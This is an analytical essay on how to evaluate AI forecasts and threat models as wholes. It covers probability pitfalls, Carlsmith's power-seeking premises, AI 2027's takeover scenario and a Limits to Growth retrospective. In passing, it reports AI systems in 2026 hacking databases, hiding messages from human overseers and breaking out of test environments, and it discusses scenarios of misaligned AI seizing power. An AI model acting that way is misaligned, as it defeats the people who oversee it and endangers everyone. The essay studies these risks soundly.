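# Judging AI Scenarios and Worldviews as Wholes

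## What a scenario is and why scoring its claims one by one falls short

People often set out their expectations about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) as a scenario, a connected account of how events might unfold, offered either as a forecast or as one possibility among several. A widely read example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, AI systems come close to automating all programming in early 2027, China steals the leading American company's model, and the systems speed up the research that produces their own successors. By the end of the year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the American company keeps racing, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company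 slows down a little and changes to a safer design, and people survive.

It is not obvious how to judge a scenario. It contains dozens of claims, many of which depend on one another. The most important ones are about the future, and some details will be wrong even if whoever wrote it understood the matter well. Listing the claims, waiting, and counting how many come true works badly for a scenario or a whole worldview, mostly for reasons of elementary probability. Forecasters use a similar method for separate, well-specified questions, where it works well.

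### Scenarios, worldviews, threat models and takeoff

People who plan with scenarios usually write several. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, treats a scenario as a combination of settings for a few uncertain features of the world, often with an accompanying narrative. For example, three possible dates for the arrival of human-level AI and three degrees of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios. One study that the group describes used 14 features with 47 possible values in total, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. *AI 2027* traces a single path through such a space, as did Kokotajlo's earlier "What 2026 looks like" (2021). The think tank CFG distinguishes the 2021 piece from the usual sets of branching futures for that reason.

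A worldview is a set of general beliefs about how AI and society work, from which many specific expectations follow. A clear example is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They believe that AI resembles electricity or the internet, that its economic effects will take decades to spread, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They write that they are "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and their worldview combines a description of present AI, a prediction and advice. They attach no probabilities to it, but they try to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

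One worldview can support many scenarios, so one scenario can fail without the worldview being wrong. Someone who shares the worldview behind *AI 2027* could expect superintelligence in 2031 and no theft of model weights by China.

A threat model describes a causal path by which AI could lead to serious harm. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, AIs acquire goals that differ from their makers' goals, pass those goals on to the successors they build, take over running companies and governments, and attack once robots mean they no longer need human labour. Convergence Analysis classes this path as "agential" and distinguishes it from deliberate misuse by people, accidents, and harms that competition produces though nobody wants them.

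Takeoff is the transition, fast or slow, from AI that matches people at AI research to AI that far surpasses them. In *AI 2027*, it takes about a year from the automation of coding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

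### Forecasting and preparing

Scoring a scenario requires knowing what its authors meant by it. In episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the *AI 2027* team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. The date matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication that median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario". By that description, events had about a four in five chance of running slower than the story. A slower world is therefore only weak evidence against the authors, and a scorecard that marks every late date as a miss overstates that evidence.

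Other scenarios are not presented as likely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released by the same team in July 2026, describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the governments' failure to act would not by itself make it a bad recommendation. The scenario still includes a forecast that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without such action.

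Scenarios also serve as rehearsals. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants had to respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. An exercise that reveals such a disagreement has served its purpose whether or not the scenario comes true.

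The two purposes can also conflict, because a warning that leads people to prevent the events it describes will score badly for accuracy.

### Three rules of probability

The conjunction rule says that two claims together are never more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Each detail an author adds to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, even though vivid details tend to make a story feel more likely.

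Conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B given that A holds. It tells us how to combine claims:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Two claims, A and B, are independent when A has no bearing on B, so that P(B | A) equals P(B). We can multiply their separate probabilities to get the probability that both are true only if they are independent.

Bayes' rule says how far evidence should shift belief between two hypotheses. In terms of odds:

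odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | H1) / P(evidence | H2)

A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if the hypothesis is true, so the last factor is a ratio of likelihoods. Suppose someone puts the odds of a fast takeoff versus a slow one at 1 to 4, then sees evidence that is three times as probable if takeoff is fast. The odds become 3 to 4, and the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 20 to about 43 percent. Even striking evidence doesn't change the odds if it is equally probable under both hypotheses.

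### Ten claims at 80 percent

If a story makes ten independent claims, each with probability 0.8, the whole story comes true with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. But one common cause might decide all ten claims. For example, they might all come true if AI can take over AI research and all fail if it cannot. The whole story then comes true with probability 0.8.

Claims can also be likely individually but impossible together. If ten companies need chips, the supply is enough for exactly eight, and chance decides which two go without, then the claim that any given company gets its chips has probability 0.8, but a scenario in which all ten get them has probability zero.

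| What happens | Share of claims right | Probability if independent | Probability with a common cause | Probability with the chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hold | 100% | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nine hold | 90% | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight hold | 80% | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| None holds | 0% | 0.0000001 | 0.2 | 0 |

Someone who forecasts the claims separately gives each of the ten a probability of 0.8 under all three stories. Any method that scores the claims one at a time therefore gives the same total under each story for any given set of outcomes. The Brier score, for instance, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The penalty for a forecast of 0.8 is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, so nine true claims and one false one give a total of 1.00 under every story.

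Nine hits and one miss out of ten claims mean different things depending on how the claims are linked. If the claims are independent, this is one of the most common results. If a common cause decides them all, so that they come true or fail together, this result is impossible, and anyone who believed in that cause should drop the belief even though 90 percent of the claims came true. Ten hits out of ten are about 7.4 times as probable under the common cause as under independence, so by Bayes' rule they would move someone from even odds to about 88 percent confidence in the common cause. Scoring each claim separately discards this information because it ignores the links between the claims.

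Critics of scenarios sometimes ignore the links between claims too. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supposed that the story needs eight unlikely developments, gave each a probability of 5 percent, treated them as independent "for simplicity", and arrived at about 4 in 100 billion. If all eight had a common cause, the same 5 percent figures would allow the whole story a probability as high as 5 percent, more than a billion times larger. The right figure is presumably somewhere between the two. But Lifland describes the story as a feedback loop, in which more capable AI speeds up research and faster research makes AI more capable, so independence is an especially poor assumption. Marcus himself complains that everything later in the story depends on its first step.

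*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, reports both sides of an old dispute over scenario writing. Defenders of scenarios like that a concrete story forces critics to say which step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a series of individually plausible steps can make an implausible whole. The sceptics are mathematically right, because in the chip shortage example a critic can accept the 80 percent probability for each company and still rule out the story. Defenders need to ask critics instead which step is implausible *given all the steps before it*. In the example, it is the ninth company getting its chips, which is impossible once eight companies have theirs.

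### Counting, waiting and being wrong in detail

A scorer must also decide what counts as one claim and how much each claim weighs. Suppose a scenario makes nine correct claims about spending on chips and one false claim about takeoff. The scenario scores 90 percent if all claims weigh the same, but 50 percent if the takeoff claim gets half of the weight. Nothing in the scenario's text settles which weighting is right, and an author who wants a high score can pad the story with safe predictions.

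Worse, the safe predictions can be checked first. Lifland says that through the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly describes AI getting better, especially at coding, and starting to speed up AI research. Many people who reject the intelligence explosion it predicts for 2027 could have expected much of that. Where they did, both sides gave the early events nearly the same probability, so a correct prediction barely changes the odds on the claims people argue about. An early success supports a later claim only to the extent that the two are connected, and that connection is usually what people dispute.

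Some of the largest claims can be tested only when it is too late for the result to be of use. Lifland puts the point of no return in the race ending at about the end of 2027. The next two years go well for people in many ways. The United States and China also strike a deal over their AIs, but this happens in both endings, so it doesn't show which one is under way. Someone in that world who scored the claims one by one could not score the decisive claim until 2030, when the AIs kill people.

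The RAND review finds the same gap in AGI forecasting generally. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because no such forecast had resolved when they wrote. They also cite an analysis of 95 AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Single teams or individuals typically build the influential forecasting models. These models have drawn thoughtful critiques, but independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The review synthesizes published work and adds no new data. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers checked it.

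The paper recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These would show who is well calibrated in the short run, that is, whose 80 percent forecasts come true about 80 percent of the time. The paper also warns that this skill may not carry over to distant and vaguely defined events. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and specialists still disagreed widely about AI after months of structured debate. Resolving more questions would help, but it would not by itself show how well a good record on next year's benchmarks predicts accuracy about takeoff.

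Lifland acknowledges that the authors traded likelihood for specificity in the details. They had to give their AIs some particular goal, for example, and he recalls that they gave the one they chose perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. Choosing the most probable event at every point would not have solved the problem, because the resulting story can still be unlikely as a whole, and too uneventful. He imagines a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. In any single month, most likely nothing strange happens, but the chance of 36 such months in a row is only about one in three.

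A detailed scenario is almost certainly false somewhere, so pointing out a false detail refutes very little. But an author can then dismiss any false claim as a detail, even one the whole argument depends on, unless there is some way to tell which claims are essential.

Three families of methods try to judge a scenario or worldview as a whole. In a retrospective, a researcher compares an old scenario or forecast with what happened, and can separate errors in its reasoning from errors in its starting assumptions. In research-programme appraisal, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed for scientific theories, the researcher follows a worldview over the years and checks whether its defenders' revisions predict new facts or only explain away failures. In Bayesian model comparison, the researcher works out how probable each rival worldview made all the evidence together, including the links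 between pieces of evidence, and multiplies the odds between two worldviews by the ratio of those probabilities.

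## Carlsmith's six premises and the trouble with multiplying steps

An author can assess a story step by step and still account for the links between its claims by giving each claim a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. In principle, multiplying those numbers gives the probability of the whole story.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the most careful attempt of this kind for a threat model. Carlsmith was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and left in late 2025 to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. The threat the paper examines is that AI systems with the wrong objectives will seek power, because power helps with almost any objective, and that people will permanently lose control to them.

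The argument is about what he calls APS systems. They are *advanced* (better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion), they *plan* in pursuit of objectives, and they are *strategically aware*, meaning that they understand reasonably well what gaining power over humans would do for them. His six premises say that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
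2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
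6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity (95 percent).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true, so they multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The fifth figure is fairly low because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A disaster on that scale is far less severe than the end of human control, and Carlsmith thought the world might respond effectively before things got that bad.

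Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10 percent. Adding just ten percentage points to the probability of each of the third, fourth and fifth premises is enough to raise the product from 5 percent to 9.

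### Twelve reviewers and a panel of superforecasters

Twelve reviewers assessed the same argument, and most of them assigned probabilities to its premises. The reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also asked a panel of superforecasters about the premises.

| Premise | Original (2021) | Garfinkel | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (median) |
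|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 15% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 44% | 0.2% |
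| Overall probability they gave | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 65% | 1% |

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, a factor of almost four million. Seven were below 5 percent. The lowest estimate comes almost entirely from two answers, 0.1 percent for the alignment premise and 0.5 percent for disempowerment.

So although the method doesn't produce agreement, it shows where people disagree, which you couldn't learn by comparing only the totals of 5 percent and 1 percent. The superforecasters were more inclined than Carlsmith to believe the first three premises. But they disagreed with him about what happens after someone deploys a dangerous system, and about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. That last question is partly ethical, so a forecasting record doesn't help much in answering it.

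The last two rows don't always match. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent, and one of his complaints was that arguments with many stages push estimates down. The superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of their medians. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the medians for six separate questions need not multiply to the median for all six together. But the gap should make us hesitate to treat either number as the panel's definitive estimate.

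### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's complaint goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who in 2016 named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25 percent chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

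Yudkowsky thinks three mistakes usually combine in such estimates. People don't really condition each stage on the earlier ones, even when they know they should, because it is hard to predict how much a surprise would change their minds. They forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

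A toy model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a candidate is strong and wins each stage with probability 0.95, and a 90 percent chance that he is weak and wins each with probability 0.45. Seen from the start, every stage is a coin toss:

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5

Six coin tosses give 1.6 percent. The correct probability of six wins is

0.1 × 0.95^6 + 0.9 × 0.45^6 ≈ 0.08

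which is five times as high. A candidate who has already won four times is probably one of the strong ones, and his chance of winning the last two stages is 68 percent. The forecaster in this example has made no error about any single stage. He has only failed to update on the earlier ones.

Is multiplying stages a fallacy in itself, or only when it is done badly? Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied stage probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he added that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before building the model, how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He defends the approach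 as a way to make people think through the steps of something large and uncertain.

I think Kaufman has the better of this part of the argument.

One failed forecast about one election is weak evidence against a technique. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's text, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the tournament's top forecasters used the technique all the time. The three mistakes are real, but someone has to show that a particular estimate contains them.

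### Soares's review

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

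Carlsmith anticipated some of this. His appendix cuts the argument to three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. If the number of steps had determined his answer, the shorter version should have come out higher. But this is a weak test, since he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and admitted he had grown used to thinking in six premises.

Soares gave the three-premise version 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower total, filled it in quickly, and got 69. The longer list lowered his total by eight points, even though he knew about this bias and was looking for it. Eight points is still small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77, which Soares attributed to real disagreement about AI. Across the six premises, the two differ most on alignment (90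 percent for Soares, 40 for Carlsmith) and disempowerment (95 and 40). Together, those two differences account for a factor of five in a total gap of about thirteen.

On disempowerment, he argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so the world would rarely get a warning of that size, and would waste it if it did. As evidence, he cited governments' failure to ban risky research on viruses after COVID-19. Carlsmith, replying in the text of the review, found that example fairly compelling. He had also been thinking of raising the probability of his fifth premise to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment, which partly conceded that he hadn't conditioned enough. But he didn't accept that warnings would be useless, and expected research bans and intense international coordination if a rogue AI killed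 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

His more general answer was that arguments differ in how many independent things they require. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you requires several, so it makes sense to break it into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill is to split an argument where its uncertainties are separate and to make any common cause its own premise. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe needed at least about three premises: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a serious problem, and people have to fail to deal with it.

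The 2021 report also warns of the opposite problem, that using very few premises, or guessing at the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to happen for the conclusion to be true. A reader who only asks whether AI will take over by 2070 may not notice that the answer depends on trillion-dollar failures going uncorrected, whether or not the reader multiplies the probabilities of separate steps.

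### Splitting survival instead

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument lists requirements for catastrophe rather than for survival. Catastrophe needs six things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares sketched a reversed version, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture to survive until 2070. If the probabilities of these are 50, 75 and 60 percent, which he offered as an illustration and not as his own view, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent.

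Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three requirements were met. If humanity still has a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one is missing, its total chance of survival rises from 22.5 to about 46 percent. Yudkowsky's point about overlooked routes therefore applies to both outcomes, because leaving routes out lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome has the list of requirements.

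*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival, and sorts the ways it could happen into four kinds. In a technical plateau, science never produces extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In alignment, powerful AI exists but its goals don't lead it to destroy us, and in oversight, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures. The paper looks a few thousand years ahead and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so its totals aren't directly comparable with a forecast for 2070.

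If each story has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent. An optimist who puts each chance at 90 percent gets a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a pessimist who puts each at 10 percent gets 66 percent. The optimist therefore thinks survival about three times as likely as the pessimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly put this ratio at 6,561, which is the ratio between the two risks of destruction.

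They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75 percent chance in the remaining cases to keep the risk to 5 percent. They think each story faces serious obstacles. For example, a ban has to hold even though every participant in the race gains by breaking it, and oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. In a reply, Svarc asks whether such obstacles make the optimist's high confidence in each story unreasonable, which the argument seems to need. Another reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out.

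That changes the burden of proof, but destruction still requires four failures, so the probabilities are still multiplied. Carlsmith's appendix contains a similar version, with 35 percent for no APS systems, 65 percent for no serious alignment gap and 80 percent for no disempowerment. A fifth survival story at 50 percent would halve the philosophers' 6.25 percent, while splitting a story into its own requirements raises the risk. They say, for instance, that a ban requires decision-makers to be convinced of the danger, to judge that it outweighs the benefits, and to coordinate. If each of these has a 50 percent chance, a ban has a 12.5 percent chance, and the overall risk rises from 6.25 to about 11 percent.

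The table shows what happens to someone who answers "50 percent" to every question.

| How the question is split | When catastrophe happens | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises for catastrophe | All six are true | 1.6% |
| Three premises for catastrophe | All three are true | 12.5% |
| Four survival stories | All four fail | 6.25% |
| Four survival stories with three requirements each | Every story lacks at least one requirement | 59% |
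| Three requirements for survival | At least one is missing | 87.5% |

Nobody with consistent beliefs would answer like this, because consistent probabilities for a single, fixed event give the same total however one splits it. But people rarely have consistent beliefs about such questions before they start, and the table shows how much the choice of split can change their estimate if they fall back on moderate numbers. A sensible precaution is to estimate the risk using at least two splits, one listing what catastrophe needs and one listing what survival needs, and to find out why the answers differ.

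A 2026 forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, shows the same sensitivity in one person's estimates. Its writer works through 11 claims, any one of which would avert doom. A year earlier, this method had given a 37.5 percent chance of doom, which various corrections cut to 3.38 percent. New evidence raised the uncorrected figure only to 42.22 percent. The final estimate rose fivefold, to 17.42 percent, because the writer dropped most of the corrections and instead averaged 42.22 percent with the superforecasters' 0.88 percent, giving the superforecasters 60 percent of the weight. The writer concedes that a logarithmic average would also have been defensible. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 5 percent. The choice of averaging method therefore changes the estimate by about 12 percentage points, whereas a year of new evidence raised the uncorrected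 figure by less than 5.

### El Louadi's test of each link

One can also test a story's steps without assigning them probabilities, by asking whether anyone has observed them. Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, applied this test to *AI 2027* and to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks both rest on the same chain of steps, in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and turns out to be lethally misaligned. Writing in November 2025, he found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no intractable lethal misalignment, and concluded that the thesis mainly distracts from surveillance and the concentration of power.

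Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. One chart shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of an explosion, but he computed the line from the growth in computing power and an assumed scaling law, so it would have been smooth however the models performed. Another shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, but gains have to shrink as scores approach the test's maximum.

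El Louadi also argues that we must make "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" because sixty years have passed without an intelligence explosion. But *AI 2027* places the explosion in 2027, so seeing none by November 2025 was almost equally likely whether the story was right or wrong. Not every threat model needs the first link, either. Carlsmith's relies little on self-improvement, and Cappelen and colleagues note that millions of AIs at roughly human level could be dangerous without superintelligence.

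Of his claims, the description of current models as "narrow" is now the most outdated. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* recounts that by mid-2026, AI had produced major breakthroughs across mathematics and computer science, and agents had become far more capable. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

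Carlsmith's judgment about strategic awareness also needs revising. The forum post describes AI systems that hacked into other organisations' databases and sent one another messages designed to be invisible to human overseers. Hiding messages from overseers requires some understanding of what they can see, but it doesn't show that a system understands what it would gain from lasting power over people.

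Misalignment caused no catastrophe in 2026, so he is still right that nobody has observed lethal misalignment. He also wrote that standard techniques were cutting catastrophic failure rates by orders of magnitude each year. That claim is harder to defend now that, according to the same post, OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted they cannot prevent their models from breaking out of test environments.

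The verdict on self-improvement has changed least. In September 2026 Axios still described an AI that builds supercharged versions of itself as a feared possibility. But El Louadi's standard requires improvement that is sustained, open-ended and autonomous, and *AI 2027* meets it only late in its story. Before that, AI speeds up human researchers, so someone applying his test inside the story would find no self-improvement until shortly before the superintelligence arrived.

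The incidents of 2026 also bear on the dispute between Soares and Carlsmith about warnings. They made the forum poster more hopeful, because companies and officials were paying attention and the danger seemed to be growing gradually. But the incidents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and it is too early to say whether the attention will lead to a fix.

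## The Limits to Growth compared with fifty years of data

The scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) are among the oldest detailed scenarios and among those most often compared with real-world data. The Club of Rome, an international think tank, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meadows, Randers, Meadows and Behrens (1972) warned that continued growth in population and industry would overshoot what the planet could support and probably lead to collapse during the twenty-first century. By collapse they meant a steep fall in living standards and then in population, not extinction.

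The scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* came from a computer model, so each one is a set of curves that anyone can compare with real statistics. One set of equations links all the curves, which makes the book a good test case for judging a scenario as a whole.

### World3 and its scenarios

The model, World3, simulates the world as a single unit from 1900 to 2100. It tracks population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. The team built it with system dynamics, a method that represents how quantities affect one another over time, often after a delay.

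Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital (factories and machines) produces more output, part of which builds still more capital. Deaths and worn-out machines slow this growth. Delays make overshoot possible, because growth continues for years after damage begins. Some carcinogens, for instance, take up to 20 years to affect people's health.

In the standard run, resource depletion ends growth. Extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital until about half of the original resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter of the resources are left. Too little capital remains to replace worn-out machines, so industry shrinks, and farming and health care shrink with it.

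| Scenario | What it assumes | How growth ends |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (the standard run) | The patterns of 1900–1970 continue | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Business as usual with more resources (BAU2) | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Ample resources, recycling, pollution control, higher farm yields, better birth control | Late collapse in the 1972 version, milder decline in the 2004 version |
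| Stabilized world | Similar technology, plus deliberate limits on family size and industrial growth | No collapse, and a high standard of living |

*The Limits to Growth* says that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and that its model is valid only until growth ends, because people would behave differently during a collapse. But it also says that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century". That is a conditional forecast, and its deadline is in the 2070s.

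### How to score a set of curves

Graham Turner, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, developed the method that later researchers adapted. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. Data from before 1970 would have been a poor test because the 1972 team had fitted World3 to those years.

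He first needed a statistic for each of the model's eight published curves. Population was easy, but nobody measures total "persistent pollution", so he used the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900 as a proxy. For services, which in World3 means mostly health and education, he tried both literacy and electricity use per person. He then rescaled most of the data to equal the model's values in 1970, so that any gap had to appear after that date.

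Three measures describe the gap. One is the difference in level at the end of the period, as a percentage of the real value. Another is the difference in the rate of change at that date, which shows whether the curves are drawing apart. The third, the normalised root mean square deviation, covers the whole period:

NRMSD = √(average of (scenario − data)²) / average of data

Suppose the data are 100, 110 and 120 at three dates, and a scenario gives 100, 115 and 132. The final gap in level is 10 percent. The squared gaps are 0, 25 and 144, which average about 56. The square root of that is 7.5, and dividing it by the data's average of 110 gives an NRMSD of about 0.07. This looks like a good fit even though the scenario grew 70 percent too fast over the last interval, rising by 17 while the data rose by 10. The fit will soon be much worse.

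### Turner's results

Turner treated gaps of up to 20 percent in level and 50 percent in rate of change as within the uncertainty of the data and the model. The table gives the gaps in 2000. A plus sign means the scenario was above the data. Where the table gives a range, he used two proxies or two estimates.

| Variable | Standard run: level | Standard run: rate of change | Comprehensive technology: level | Stabilized world: level |
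|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | +25% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | −15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | +70% | −10% | 0% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | +80% to +415% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +25% to +470% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Food per person | −5% | −30% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +10% | +35% | +10% |
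| Persistent pollution | +15% | +80% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run clearly fit the data best on levels, with an NRMSD below 20 percent for every variable except the death rate. Turner concluded that the match was within the uncertainty of nearly all the data in both size and trend. But in his own table, the standard run exceeds his 50 percent limit on trends for deaths, resources and pollution, and for services on one of the two proxies.

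The perfect score on population is also somewhat suspect, because the model's birth rate was too high, its death rate was much too high, and the two errors cancelled. Turner argued that a broad match is evidence that the model is sound, since a serious flaw in one part of such an interconnected model would spread and spoil the other outputs. But flaws can also offset each other, as they did with births and deaths, and leave an output looking accurate.

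We also can't conclude much about whether World3 is right from the standard run's better fit to the data. The stabilized run assumed that from 1975 everyone had perfect birth control and wanted two children on average, and that industry more or less stopped expanding. Nobody adopted those policies, so the data show only that the scenario's assumptions were false, which was already known, and not whether the policies would have worked. Turner accepted that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model.

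The collapse depends on resources running down, but the resource data could hardly separate the scenarios. Turner's low estimate of the world's original energy resources left 76 percent remaining in 2000, and his high estimate left 91 percent. The standard run was about 5 percent below the low estimate, comprehensive technology matched the high one, and the stabilized world fell between the two, so each scenario was within Turner's 20 percent limit on at least one estimate. On either estimate, the world was still far from having used half its resources, the point at which extraction costs start to climb. The pollution data have a similar limitation, because pollution had reached only 2.7 times its 1970 level, and World3 doesn't take a tenth off life expectancy until pollution is 40 times that level.

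So the comparison covered only years in which every scenario shows the economy growing. A forecaster extending the trends of 1970 might have done about as well, without any theory of limits. Turner didn't include such a benchmark, so it is hard to say how much World3's feedback loops contributed to its accuracy.

### A date for the downturn

Turner later extended the data to about 2010 and again found that the standard run matched them most closely. In that run, industrial output per person starts to fall sharply in about 2015, death rates rise from 2020 and population falls from about 2030. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner 2014) suggested that the early stages of collapse could come within a decade or "might even be underway", although its figures for industrial output ended in 2007.

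Besides comparing curves, he looked for the mechanism behind the collapse. If machines in the oil industry use about as much energy as machines elsewhere, the share of capital used for extraction roughly equals the share of energy used for it. That share is 1 divided by the energy return on investment, which is the energy a field yields for each unit used to extract it. Estimates of 10 to 20 for oil imply a share of 5 to 10 percent, close to World3's figure for a resource that is half gone.

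This is better evidence than another matching curve because it concerns the cause of the predicted turn. But at the halfway point World3's cost curve has only just begun to rise, so the steep part, which produces the collapse, remained untested.

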